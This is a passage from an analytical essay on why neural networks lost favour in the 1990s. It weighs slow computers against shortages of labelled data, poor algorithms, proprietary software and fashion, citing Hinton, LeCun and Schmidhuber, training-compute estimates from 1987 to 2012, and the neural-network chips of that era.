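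Dauphin, Pascanu and colleagues offered an answer in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014). At a local minimum, the error curves upwards in every direction. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down at a point where the slope is zero, such a point would be a minimum about once in a thousand times with ten weights, and practically never with thousands. Nearly all such points would be saddle points, where the error still falls in some direction.

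Dauphin and colleagues found a similar pattern in small networks trained on shrunken images, even though real networks do not behave like coin tosses. The higher the error at a flat point, the more directions led down from it. Any true minima should therefore have errors close to the lowest possible. This argument rests on approximations and small experiments, and it does not prove that large networks never get stuck. Gradient descent can also crawl for a long time near a saddle point, and a researcher who could run only a few dozen passes through the data might easily have mistaken the saddle point for a minimum.

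The single optimum of a support vector machine was a smaller advantage than it seemed. Hinton explained in his lecture that the machine has only one layer of adjustable weights, on top of features it does not learn. Even with the best possible weights, it can still perform worse than a network that has mediocre weights but learns its own features.

Researchers also worried about overfitting. In *Fitting Elephants*, Mitra (2021) describes the traditional rule that a model should have fewer parameters than there are measurements to fit. By this rule, a network with more weights than training examples should memorise the examples and fail on new ones. But NETtalk had more than three times as many weights as its first training text had letters, and it still got most of the phonemes right in new text. In 2003, Simard and colleagues trained a fully connected network with over 600,000 weights on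 50,000 digits. It misread only 1.6% of the test set, even without training on distorted copies of the digits.

Peter Bartlett gave a theoretical explanation in his 1997 paper *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important than the size of the network*. Suppose the absolute values of the weights into each unit sum to at most A. For a network with one hidden layer, Bartlett's limit on how far the test error can exceed a measure of the training error is proportional to A³ × √(log n / m), ignoring some logarithmic factors, where n is the number of inputs and m the number of examples. This limit does not depend on the number of weights. Training that begins with small weights and stops early tends to keep them small, so a large network need not overfit.

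This answer was available before the decline was complete but did not stop it. One reason may be that it gave no useful numbers. For MNIST, with 784 inputs, 60,000 examples and A = 10, the expression comes to about 10.5, but an error rate cannot exceed 1.

### The 1995 bets

Larry Jackel and Vapnik, who worked in the group Jackel headed at Bell Laboratories, bet on how these questions would turn out. The group had developed both LeNet-5 and the support vector machine. Hinton showed the written bet in his 2012 lecture and paraphrased its terms. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand theoretically why large networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that they would not, with a side bet that he would win anyway if he worked it out himself. He also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks.

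Hinton judged that both men were wrong. The practical bet looks lost by 2003, when a convolutional network held the MNIST record. If Hinton's paraphrase is complete, neither bet mentioned faster computers or larger datasets. Two of the best-informed people in the field were arguing about theory, which suggests that computing power was not the main point in dispute. The hardware may still have been inadequate, since people can misjudge what is holding them back.

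### Faster machines, less interest

Moravec's own figures count against his thesis. In *The big freeze* (1998), as in his other accounts, the computing power available to an AI program stayed flat until 1990 and then doubled every year. Backpropagation became popular at the end of that flat period, when machines were slowest, and lost its following after they had become several hundred times faster. If slow computers were the main obstacle, one would expect backpropagation to have gained followers as machines got faster.

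Moravec's thesis is about what programs can do, not how popular a method is. Networks improved as machines got faster, from the zip-code network to LeNet-5, so by that measure the decade fits the thesis fairly well. Still, it would be odd for most researchers to abandon a method that was pulling ahead of its competitors, so the competitors must have been improving too.

Support vector machines ran on the same new computers as neural networks. Training one involves comparing pairs of examples, and MNIST's 60,000 training digits make about 1.8 billion pairs. Comparing each pair once takes 784 multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of 2.8 trillion FLOP. At 10 MFLOPS, LeCun's figure for a typical workstation of the period, this would take more than three days. The same calculation for the 7,291 zip-code digits would take about 23 minutes. These are rough estimates, because practical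 programs skip many pairs and compute others repeatedly. Faster computers therefore made larger problems practical for support vector machines too, and gave neural networks no special advantage.

That should change as datasets grow. Ten times as many examples make a hundred times as many pairs, while one pass through the data with a network requires only ten times as much computation. This advantage was not obvious at the time. *Neural Networks and Other Numerical Learning Techniques for Pattern Recognition*, by LeCun, Bengio, Vapnik and colleagues, grouped the two methods together as gradient-based algorithms when discussing very large datasets.

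The ImageNet contest later gave some support to the idea that neural networks outperform other methods only at a large scale. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, on computers far faster than those of the 1990s, but Understanding AI reports that the 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 winner. A convolutional network won in 2012, beating the 2011 result by ten percentage points.

On this view, networks below a certain scale are no more accurate than rival methods and are harder to use, and researchers in 1998 were still working below that scale. Hinton's later estimate that computers had been thousands of times too slow is consistent with this, since even a machine 500 times faster than those of 1990 might have been too slow. Digit recognition could hardly have revealed the advantage of a larger network, because the methods in the MNIST table were all within one percentage point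 of each other, which left very little to gain.

This is the best reply to the timing problem, but it is much easier to make in hindsight. In 1998 nobody could easily tell whether a method needed more computation or had reached its limit, and early attempts to apply networks to larger and more complex images had gone badly. The reply also leaves open how much people could have achieved with the computers they had.

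The record-breaking network of 2003 suggests that neural networks could have done somewhat better on digits in the late 1990s. Judging by its published design, it had about 306,000 connections, slightly fewer than LeNet-5, but it made half as many errors. Part of the improvement came from elastic distortions, which imitate the small uncontrolled movements of a writer's hand. With simpler distortions, such as shifting and rotating the digits, the same network misread 0.6% of them instead of 0.4%. Simard and colleagues also had hardware about 30 times faster than that of eight years earlier, so they could make hundreds of passes through the training set. At 10 MFLOPS, 300 passes would have taken about a month. A determined researcher could have done this in 1998, but each mistake in the set-up would have meant another month of training, and a support vector machine was nearly as accurate with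 far less trouble.

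## How do Hinton, LeCun and others explain the slump?

Several researchers who stayed with neural networks through the slump later explained it. Most blame slow computers, but almost none blame them alone, and they mention a shortage of labelled data at least as often. Geoffrey Hinton, a co-author of the 1986 paper on backpropagation, has explained the slump at least five times, giving different causes.

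### Hinton's changing account

The earliest explanation is probably in *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, the abstract of a talk by Hinton. Hinton wrote that deep networks fell out of favour for two reasons: it was hard to get enough labelled data to train millions of weights, and it was hard to find good values for those weights. He did not mention slow computers. The abstract is undated, but it presents unsupervised pretraining as the solution to both problems, which suggests an early date.

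A slide by Hinton and colleagues from his 2012 online course lists "the real reasons" why backpropagation failed in the 1990s. The first is that computers were thousands of times too slow. The others are that labelled datasets were hundreds of times too small, and that deep networks were too small and started from badly chosen weights. In the lecture, Hinton explained that the starting weights were usually too small, so the error signal died out on its way back through the layers. He called the limitation practical rather than theoretical. He also restricted the claim to tasks like vision and speech, where the data are complicated but not very noisy. For noisy data with few dimensions, he thought it made sense to try a support vector machine.

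His slides for *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, from about January 2015, contain a harsher version. "We all drew the wrong conclusions about why it failed," Hinton wrote, and gave four reasons:

- Labelled datasets were thousands of times too small.
- Computers were millions of times too slow.
- Researchers chose the starting weights "in a stupid way".
- They used the wrong non-linearity, meaning the function that turns a unit's total input into its output.

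The 2012 slide is about the 1990s and the 2015 slide is about 1986, which helps explain the jump from thousands to millions. By Moravec's figures, the computing power available to an AI program grew 500-fold between 1990 and 1998. If computers were still a thousand times too slow in 1998, those of 1986 were about 500,000 times too slow. The Bell Laboratories group's training set also grew about eightfold between 1989 and 1998, roughly the difference between "thousands" and "hundreds".

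The 2015 slides are less consistent about algorithms. One says that backpropagation in deep networks can get stuck in solutions far from the best, while another says that pretraining is not necessary for the optimisation to work, only helpful when labels are scarce. Hinton added that anyone with enough computing power should always use far more parameters than labels. His example was the brain, which has about 10¹⁴ connections and lives for about 10⁹ seconds, or 100,000 connections for every second of experience. On this view, labels remain scarce even with faster computers, because faster computers make it worthwhile to train networks too large for the labels available.

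In *Boltzmann Machines*, his Nobel lecture of 8 December 2024, Hinton did not blame slow computers for the slump. A Boltzmann machine is a network whose units switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on their inputs. It has to settle into a statistical balance before its weights can be adjusted, which takes a very long time in a large network with large weights. Hinton called the original version "much too slow" and sped it up by changing the method. Seventeen years after he and Terrence Sejnowski found the learning procedure, he removed the connections between hidden units, so that these units settle in one step when the network is given data. For the other half of the procedure, he found a rough shortcut that worked well in practice.

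Between 2006 and 2011, the laboratories of Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun used stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines to pretrain ordinary networks. Researchers then found other ways to choose starting weights and stopped using the machines. Hinton compared the machines to an enzyme because they had helped the field move from believing that deep networks would never work to seeing that they could. This account gives more weight than his others to a change of mind and the algorithm that caused it. But he had won the prize partly for Boltzmann machines, so he had good reason to build the lecture around them.

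A year later Hinton again blamed a lack of resources. At a *Financial Times* conference in London on 6 November 2025, he recalled training a tiny network in about 1984 to predict the next word in a sequence (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He said it took forty years to get from there to today's language models because "we didn't have the compute and we didn't have the data". He did not mention starting weights or non-linearities this time.

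### LeCun, Schmidhuber and Li

LeCun gave his explanation in February 2019 at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference, a meeting of chip designers. He named four causes of the slump:

- the performance of computers at the time;
- the small number of applications for which it was worth the cost of collecting a large labelled dataset;
- the effort of writing flexible programs to simulate neural networks;
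- the reluctance of many research institutions to release software as open source, which lets anyone use and change the code.

LeCun also named four causes for the resurgence around 2013: improved methods, larger datasets, cheap GPUs that could do about a trillion operations a second, and open-source libraries. The last three match causes he gave for the slump, but he didn't include a lack of good methods among those causes, even though he put improved methods first here. He wrote that the basic techniques had been around since the late 1980s. Yet if better methods helped to end the slump, the lack of them must have helped to prolong it. Elsewhere in the paper he says that two later inventions, rectified linear units and dropout (switching off random units during training), made it possible to train networks of a dozen layers without pretraining. His account therefore supports the weak form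 of the compute-bottleneck thesis and counts against the strong form.

LeCun describes the effects of fashion, though he does not list it as a cause. Around 2003 he, Hinton and Bengio began a series of workshops and summer schools to revive interest in neural networks. Before 2012, convolutional networks set records in tasks such as detecting pedestrians, but computer vision specialists largely ignored them.

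He also made the stronger claim that hardware limits the ideas researchers come up with. From the 1950s to the 1980s, neural networks used units that were either on or off, largely because multiplication was slow and such units require only addition. Backpropagation needs units whose output changes smoothly, and LeCun says these became practical only when workstations approached a million multiplications and additions a second. If he is right, slow computers delayed backpropagation itself as well as its applications.

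But people had worked out backpropagation on slower machines. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, credits Seppo Linnainmaa with publishing it in 1970. He also says that Shun-Ichi Amari and a student used gradient descent to train a network with two layers of adjustable weights in the late 1960s. So LeCun's argument may explain why backpropagation became popular so late, but it does not explain when it was discovered.

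Under the heading "It's the Hardware, Stupid!", Schmidhuber argues that the recent breakthroughs came from algorithms of the last millennium and would have been impossible without faster machines. By his estimate, computation has become ten times cheaper every five years since 1941, when Konrad Zuse's Z3 could do about one operation a second. But even he does not credit hardware alone. In the next section, he adds that using these ideas on modern hardware took a great deal of software engineering and many clever algorithms. He also calls vanishing and exploding gradients, which are error signals that shrink or grow as they pass back through many layers, the "fundamental" problem of deep learning.

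Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, cited only a lack of data when she spoke on the 2025 panel. Around 2006 she was trying to get programs to recognise everyday objects, but they struggled with examples they had not seen before. She had tried Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks, and concluded that they needed more data. Over three years, her team built a collection of 15 million labelled images in 22,000 categories.

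The simplest version comes from the press. According to MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017), it took 26 years after the 1986 paper "before increasing computational power made good on the discovery". None of the participants' accounts puts the delay down to computing power alone:

| Account | Computing power | Labelled data | Algorithms | Software | Fashion or mistaken beliefs |
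|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, undated abstract | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Hinton and colleagues, 2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Hinton's slides, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | In passing |
| LeCun, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Only for the revival | Yes | In passing |
| Schmidhuber, 2022 | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Hinton, Nobel lecture, 2024 | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Hinton on the panel, 2025 | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
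| Li on the panel, 2025 | – | Yes | – | – | – |

These researchers say little about fashion in the field, although they suffered from it. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton say a little more in their 2015 *Nature* review, where they discuss the fear of poor local minima.

### How reliable are these accounts?

Most of these people have a stake in the answer. If slow computers were the only problem, the critics of backpropagation were wrong. Schmidhuber gains the most from a hardware explanation, because he traces much of modern deep learning to his own group's work in 1990 and 1991. If those ideas needed only faster machines, later researchers contributed less. He acknowledges the apparent conflict of interest. Li built the dataset that she says was missing, and LeCun co-wrote one of the simulators that he says were a burden to develop.

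The occasion for the 2025 panel encouraged this kind of answer. The speakers had won a prize for work on algorithms, hardware and datasets, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Hinton among seven engineers to win 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize* (2025). Bill Dally of the chip company Nvidia, for example, talked about GPUs. He recalled using 48 of them to repeat an experiment that Google had run on 16,000 ordinary processors.

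Hinton is more convincing when he criticises his own side. He had nothing to gain by admitting that he and his colleagues chose poor starting weights and the wrong non-linearity. These admissions also count against the strong form of the thesis, since faster computers would not have corrected either mistake.

His multipliers are weaker evidence. A computer can only be too slow for a particular goal, and Hinton does not name one beyond the conditions in which backpropagation "would really shine". If he was comparing old computers with the ones on which networks succeeded, the ratio reflects how much computing power the successful researchers had, which may have been more than they needed.

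Other participants' figures at least suggest that Hinton had the growth of hardware roughly right. LeCun put a typical 1990s workstation at 10 MFLOPS and a GPU at a trillion operations a second, which is 100,000 times as fast. Schmidhuber's rule implies that the same money bought about 160,000 times as much computation in 2012 as in 1986. Both factors fall between the thousands and the millions that Hinton cited.

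Researchers may also remember the difficulties as worse than they were. LeCun wrote in 2019 that training a simple convolutional network to read handwritten characters could take weeks. His group's best-known networks, the zip-code network and LeNet-5, each took three days at most to train, though he may have been thinking of slower machines or longer experiments.

A more basic problem is that the participants inferred these causes later, from what had changed by the time networks succeeded. Hinton said in 2025 that he and his colleagues had not known they were short of computing power and data, and could not understand why backpropagation wasn't solving everything.

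Some people did notice the limits of their machines, as Sejnowski and Rosenberg did with NETtalk. Jacobs (2025), an investor who interviewed Hinton and Jeff Dean together, reports that Dean, now Google's chief scientist, wrote his undergraduate thesis in 1990 on running neural networks on parallel computers. But people could want faster machines without knowing that a network thousands of times larger would do far better, and none of these accounts claims that anyone knew this in 1990.

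Researchers could easily give up on a method for reasons other than slow computers. In a 2012 lecture, Hinton said that he, Rumelhart and Williams worked out backpropagation in 1981, tried it on a problem and dropped it, apparently because of that one experiment's poor results. When he went back to the same problem in 1985, the method worked fairly well. He did not say what had changed, but computers had certainly not become thousands of times faster in four years.

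### Was software the missing piece?

LeCun puts more emphasis on software than the others do, and he had first-hand experience of the problem. In 1987 he and Léon Bottou began writing SN, a neural network simulator, for their own research. Bottou and LeCun (1988), in *SN*, described the first version. The history page of Lush, as the program was later called, traces its development:

- 1987: The first version runs on the Amiga, a home computer.
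- 1988: LeCun moves it to Sun workstations and adds networks with shared weights, which convolutional networks require.
- 1989: Neuristique, a French company, begins selling a version for Unix computers, while AT&T develops its own.
- 1992: Bottou and LeCun add a matrix engine, a compiler and a library for gradient-based learning to AT&T's version.
- 2001: AT&T releases its code as open source.
- 2002: Bottou, LeCun and a colleague at the NEC Research Institute release the combined system as Lush.

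By then Neuristique had released part of its own code, the interpreter for the programming language Lisp. The Lush page dates the release to 2000, while Bottou's page *Neuristique s.a* dates it to around 1997. Bottou also recalls that the first version of SN could run convolutional networks.

The dates give LeCun's explanation some support. AT&T kept its improved version to itself for nine years, during which most researchers gave up on neural networks. The software was also well designed. LeCun (2026) writes in a post on X that PyTorch, a library now widely used to build neural networks, still uses the names of the operations in the 1992 matrix engine. Outsiders who wanted to train a convolutional network had to write much of this software themselves, which fits Simard and colleagues' explanation of why engineers avoided such networks.

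But outsiders did have some tools. They could buy SN from 1989, and Bottou says that leading research organisations around the world did. By the mid-1990s the commercial version included NetTool, which *SN GUI* (2024) describes as a graphical network editor. There were also free programs, and the Finnish file archive FUNET lists a simulator from 1989 for personal computers and a library with a tutorial from 1993. Some of these programs were very limited. The 1989 simulator handled 256 neurons, while that year's zip-code network had 1,000 units.

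The Bell Laboratories group is a better test, because it had the software that everyone else lacked. From 1992 it could build and train convolutional networks with its own software, SN, but it still did not produce one that could name the objects in ordinary photographs, so something other than software must have stopped it. The group also used SN to write some of the first support vector machines, the main rival to neural networks, so SN did not favour neural networks over them.

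Software therefore explains the spread of neural networks better than it explains their accuracy. LeCun makes much the same distinction, crediting methods, data and GPUs with the record results of the revival, and open-source libraries with letting other people reproduce them. The winners of the 2012 ImageNet contest then published their code, and within two years almost everyone in computer vision was using convolutional networks. The release of Lush in 2002 had no such effect; by then, LeCun writes, few people were interested in neural networks.

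Hardware limits caused part of the software problem. Bottou explains that he and LeCun chose Lisp because they could write a compact interpreter for it without slowing the system down, and they wrote highly optimised routines for the numerical work. On a machine thousands of times faster, a researcher could have trained a digit reader with a simple, inefficient program. Bottou says that Lush has since become less relevant to current work because it could not use GPUs.

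## How much computation did these networks use, and how much was available?

Hinton said that computers had been thousands or even millions of times too slow for neural networks. Such figures can be checked against estimates of training compute. AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, took about seven million times as much arithmetic to train as the zip-code network of 1989, and about 170,000 times as much as LeNet-5. A computer fast enough to train AlexNet within weeks existed by 1997, but it belonged to a nuclear weapons laboratory.

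### Two ways to estimate training compute

If a paper describes a network in enough detail, one can estimate its training compute by counting about six FLOP per connection each time the network processes an example. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI systems, points out that for a convolutional network one has to count connections rather than free parameters. The zip-code network had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 free parameters, so using the parameters would understate its training compute by a factor of nearly seven.

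The other method is to multiply the computer's peak speed by the training time and by the utilisation, which is the share of the peak speed that the program actually reaches. Utilisation is usually well below 100% because processors spend much of their time waiting for data. In its 2018 analysis *AI and Compute*, OpenAI assumed 33% for GPUs and 17% for ordinary processors unless it had better information.

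OpenAI tried both methods on AlexNet. The forward pass takes about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, and the network went through 1.2 million images 90 times. Multiplying these numbers together and by six gives a little under 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and OpenAI's own figure is 4.7 × 10¹⁷. The hardware estimate is based on two GPUs, each with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP per second, running for five to six days at 33% utilisation, which comes to 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

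According to OpenAI, the two methods often agree this well, although the hardware estimate can easily be off by a factor of two. In *Estimation*, the guide to its database, Epoch AI prefers counting where possible, because the hardware method usually depends on a guess about utilisation. Epoch labels its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, depending on how much its staff had to assume. For systems from before 2012, OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

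Epoch AI gives these figures for six well-known systems. The last column shows how long the same arithmetic would take at 10 MFLOPS, LeCun's figure for a typical workstation of the 1990s.

| System | Year | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | Time at 10 MFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| NETtalk | 1987 | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ | 47 minutes |
| Zip-code network | 1989 | 1.5 × 10¹² | 1.7 days |
| TD-Gammon | 1992 | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 21 days |
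| LSTM, a network for sequences | 1997 | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 37 days |
| LeNet-5 | 1998 | 2.8 × 10¹² | 3.2 days |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1,500 years |

TD-Gammon and LSTM each used more computation than LeNet-5, although both came earlier. The Bell Laboratories group could therefore have used several times more arithmetic in 1998 than it did, but it had less reason to. LeNet-5 had only 60,000 digits to learn from, whereas TD-Gammon and LSTM learned from examples that a program generated, which nobody had to collect and label.

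### An error in the zip-code figure

Epoch AI's figure for the zip-code network is probably wrong. The network had 64,660 connections and made 23 passes through its 7,291 training images, so it processed 167,693 images in total. At six FLOP per connection per image, training took 6.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI's figure is 23 times as large, most likely because someone multiplied by the number of passes twice.

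The speed of the machine supports the lower figure. Training took three days on a Sun workstation. According to LeCun, workstations of the late 1980s were approaching a million multiply-and-add steps a second, or 2 MFLOPS. Even at full utilisation, such a machine could have done only 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP in three days, a third of the higher figure of 1.5 × 10¹². At OpenAI's utilisation figure of 17%, it would have done 9 × 10¹⁰, close to the hand count of 6.5 × 10¹⁰.

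A comparison with LeNet-5 also supports the lower figure for the zip-code network, 6.5 × 10¹⁰. LeNet-5 had about 5.3 times as many connections and 8.2 times as many training digits, so with a similar number of passes it should have taken about 43 times as much computation. Epoch AI's figure for LeNet-5 is about 43 times the lower figure but less than twice the higher one. The database also lists another AT&T digit network from November 1989, apparently the group's follow-up to the zip-code network, at 1.8 × 10¹¹. If the higher figure were right, this network would have needed only an eighth as much arithmetic as the zip-code network, which is unlikely because its training set was larger.

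The figure of 6.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP therefore stands. The correction makes the gap to AlexNet larger, about seven million times instead of 300,000.

The estimate for NETtalk is more reliable. Fifty passes through 1,024 words of about five letters each give 256,000 examples, and training the network's 18,629 weights on them takes 2.9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP.

### Faster machines, the same few days

NETtalk, the zip-code network, LeNet-5 and AlexNet all trained for between two and six days. Dividing the training compute by the time gives the speed that each group actually got from its hardware:

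- NETtalk on a VAX minicomputer: about 0.1 MFLOPS
- The zip-code network on a Sun workstation: 0.25 MFLOPS
- LeNet-5 on one processor of a Silicon Graphics server: 11 to 16 MFLOPS
- AlexNet on two GPUs: about 1,000,000 MFLOPS

AlexNet's GPUs did arithmetic about four million times as fast as the machine that trained the zip-code network, while the training time less than doubled. By this measure, Hinton was right to say "millions" about the 1980s. His "thousands" is too low for the late 1990s, since AlexNet's GPUs were about 75,000 times as fast as the machine that trained LeNet-5.

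These groups seem to have built networks that their own machines could train in less than a week. If so, how much computation they used depended mainly on the machines they had. We can infer little from it about how much they would have used with better machines, or how much their tasks required.

### Did training compute follow the fortunes of the field?

The longer record shows a similar dependence on hardware. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of more than 100 notable systems. Until 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, roughly matching Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From 2010 to 2022 it doubled every 5.7 months, even with the largest systems excluded. The turning point is uncertain, but starting the second period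 in 2012 barely changes the result.

The networks from Bell Laboratories used a typical amount of computation for their time. The trend line from Sevilla and colleagues, calculated back from the level they give for 2010, passes through about 8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP in late 1989 and 2.5 × 10¹² in late 1998. The corrected figure for the zip-code network and the figure for LeNet-5 are both close to this line.

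OpenAI found a similar pattern in 2019, when it added systems from 1959 onwards to its analysis. Training compute doubled about every two years until 2012, and "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed, had only a small effect on it. This favours the compute-bottleneck thesis over an explanation based on fashion, because it suggests that the growth depended on hardware, whether or not the field was popular. But a winter could drive out most researchers without changing the computers of those who stayed. OpenAI also had only about ten systems from before 2012, and a trend line fitted to so few points can easily miss a pause of ten or twenty years.

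Epoch AI's larger table contains two such pauses. In 1960, training a perceptron, an early kind of neural network, took 7.2 × 10⁸ FLOP at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. No later system with a known figure exceeded this until NETtalk in 1987, which used about 40 times as much. This fits Moravec's claim that AI programs were stuck at 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. It is some of the best numerical support for his account, although about half the systems in the table from those years have no figure.

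Loss of interest might explain the same pause. LeCun recalls that interest in neural networks waned after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their critical book *Perceptrons* in 1969. For two decades, engineers built learning hardware only for adaptive filters, which clean up signals. With few people training networks, nobody had much reason to train a large one.

The second pause coincides with the slump that followed the 1990s. In November 2000 a neural language model from the University of Montreal used 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, over 2,000 times as much as LeNet-5 two years before. Apart from two language models that Google trained in 2007, no system in the table exceeded this until September 2010, although by Schmidhuber's rule computation became about a hundred times cheaper in those ten years. The Montreal figure may be too high, as the zip-code figure was. Without it, the academic record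 at the end of 2009 was still only two and a half times the 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI gives for a 2003 version of the model. For much of the slump, university researchers did not use the extra computing power that the same money could buy. A loss of interest could explain this, but a shortage of computing power cannot.

All these figures understate how much computation the research used. Sevilla and colleagues count only the final training run, because papers rarely report how many earlier runs it took to find good settings.

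### Training AlexNet in the 1990s

On a workstation running at 10 MFLOPS, training AlexNet would have taken about 1,500 years. Finishing in one year would have required a machine 1,500 times as fast, and careful programming could not have made up that difference.

The fastest computer of 1997 was ASCI Red, which had thousands of processors and was housed at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. It ran a standard benchmark at just over a trillion FLOP per second and cost tens of millions of dollars. Training AlexNet would have taken five and a half days at that speed, or between two and three weeks at a third of it.

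A third might have been optimistic. Programmers would have had to divide the network or the images among thousands of processors, which would have had to exchange their results every time the weights changed. OpenAI reports that in the two years after AlexNet most large results still used one to eight GPUs, because few groups had the software to train on more. Even in 2016, training became less efficient as researchers added processors. The approach could work, since Google trained a large network on 16,000 ordinary processors in 2012, using slightly more computation than AlexNet by Epoch AI's estimate. But that was fifteen years later, and it took one of the strongest engineering companies in the world.

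Researchers would also have needed several runs to find the right settings. Ten failed attempts, at two and a half weeks each, would have occupied the fastest computer in the world for almost six months. Training would have required a million labelled photographs too, which nobody had in 1997.

### Hanson's question: whose computer counts?

In 1998, Hanson asked Moravec whether progress depended on the median researcher's computer or on the most powerful one any AI researcher could use. Moravec's figure of 1 MIPS described the typical machine. If only the most powerful machine mattered, Moravec would have to show what that machine was between 1960 and 1990. Hanson thought that some AI researchers had used the Connection Machine before 1990.

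Moravec answered that the best machines were mostly unavailable to AI researchers. The few million dollars spent on computers for AI over decades would not have bought one serious supercomputer, let alone paid for its upkeep. Most supercomputers were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes, and even the national weather service had to use cheaper ones. The chess programs that ran on Cray and Control Data machines ran while the manufacturers were testing the machines before delivering them to the weapons laboratories.

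Several AI laboratories received Connection Machines but used them very little. Moravec's own robot program had to line up two separate grids of data repeatedly, and the processors spent most of their time passing data to one another. The next model had a more flexible network between processors, but the smallest version cost a few million dollars, and he knew of no AI project that could afford it.

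Researchers could also pool the machines they already had. Moravec ran learning programs on a few dozen workstations for weeks over the holidays, when nobody else needed them. Thirty workstations at 10 MFLOPS could do about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP in three weeks if they lost no time to communication. That is nearly 200 times the computation used to train LeNet-5, but only about 1/900 of that used to train AlexNet.

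Moravec calculated that taking the equipment from 99% of AI laboratories and giving it to the remaining 1% would have made each of those laboratories 100 times better equipped, an advantage of about seven years. He expected the political reaction to cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that the remaining laboratories would still have ten times as much computing power each, so by Moravec's logic progress should have been faster. Moravec doubted that so few people could get through enough trial and error, which implies that computer speed was not the only limit.

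In the late 1990s, the world's fastest machine could in principle have trained AlexNet. A determined academic could get perhaps a thousandth of the computation required, and the leading groups used much less than that because they saw no reason to pay for more.

The amount of computation researchers could get grew quickly. If Epoch AI's figure for the Montreal language model is right, an academic group in 2000 came within a factor of 75 of the compute later used to train AlexNet. With the lower figure from 2003, the gap was a factor of about 280. Both gaps are far smaller than the factor of 170,000 between LeNet-5 and AlexNet.

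By 2007 Google was also willing to pay for this much computation. That year it trained two language models on 400 and 1,500 processors. Epoch AI estimates their training compute at 7.7 × 10¹⁷ and 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, both more than AlexNet's. The models predicted the next word mainly from counts of how often short sequences of words appeared in a very large amount of text, not with a neural network, and Google could use this method in translation straight away. With that much hardware, Google could have trained a network of AlexNet's size five years before AlexNet if it had expected a comparable return.

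The growth in computation after 2012 also suggests that spending had been a limit. OpenAI found that the computation in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017. Better chips contributed, but the growth came mainly from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. If neural networks had been as convincing in 1998, their users could have spent more then too. The extra spending would not have closed a 170,000-fold gap at 1998 prices, because matching AlexNet's effective speed of a trillion FLOP per second would have required tens of thousands of workstations like the one that trained LeNet-5. But it would have allowed experiments hundreds of times larger than LeNet-5, which might have shown whether larger networks were worth the money.

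### Chips for neural networks

Some groups tried to get around the limit by building their own hardware. LeCun describes how Jackel's department at Bell Laboratories spent a decade on neural-network chips. In 1986 it made a 12 × 12 grid of tiny resistors, each acting as a weight. The grid used electric currents to multiply and add, but its weights were fixed once it was made. The department's next chip had 54 neurons and changeable weights, but it processed data faster than its external connections could supply it.

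The later chips, Net32k and ANNA, were extremely fast in theory. Net32k could process 320 billion connections a second. Each connection is equivalent to a multiplication and an addition, so this is 640 billion operations a second, or 40% of the peak speed of one of the GPUs that trained AlexNet twenty years later. ANNA could process 4 billion connections a second.

The chips reached these speeds by using very coarse numbers. A weight on Net32k could only be −1, 0 or +1, although several could be combined into a slightly finer one. ANNA stored its weights with 6 bits, which allows 64 different values. If these cover the range from −1 to 1, neighbouring values are about 0.03 apart. This is accurate enough to read a digit with a trained network, and ANNA's results on zip codes were comparable to those of ordinary software. But gradient descent adds up thousands of changes that are often much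 smaller than 0.03, and rounding would eliminate most of them. The chips therefore sped up the use of trained networks but not training, which was the limit that mattered for research.

Researchers at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley built machines for training neural networks. *Accelerating AI* (McLellan, 2018) reports a talk by Krste Asanović, who joined the project as a graduate student. In 1989 the institute was working on the Ring Array Processor, which combined up to 40 signal processors to train large networks for speech recognition. It was fast and flexible, but at more than $100,000 it was too expensive to give to every researcher.

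The group then began to design its own chips. Before the first was ready, the speech researchers had changed their network and needed a different chip, so the engineers decided to make the hardware programmable. They also planned a supercomputer, CNS-1, that would run a network of a million units, each with a thousand connections, a hundred times a second. That takes 200 billion operations a second, about 20,000 times what a 10-MFLOPS workstation could do. They abandoned the design when they realised that nobody could write the software. Even the compiler for one of its processors was too complicated.

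Their final, more modest design took a standard type of processor, for which good programming tools already existed, and added a unit that could do eight multiply-and-add steps at once. In 1995 the group built 35 SPERT-2 boards with this chip and sent them to nine research sites, some of which used them until 2004. At 40 million cycles a second, one board could do 640 million operations a second, about 64 times as many as LeCun's typical workstation. However, the board's operations were on whole numbers, which are less convenient for training than floating-point numbers.

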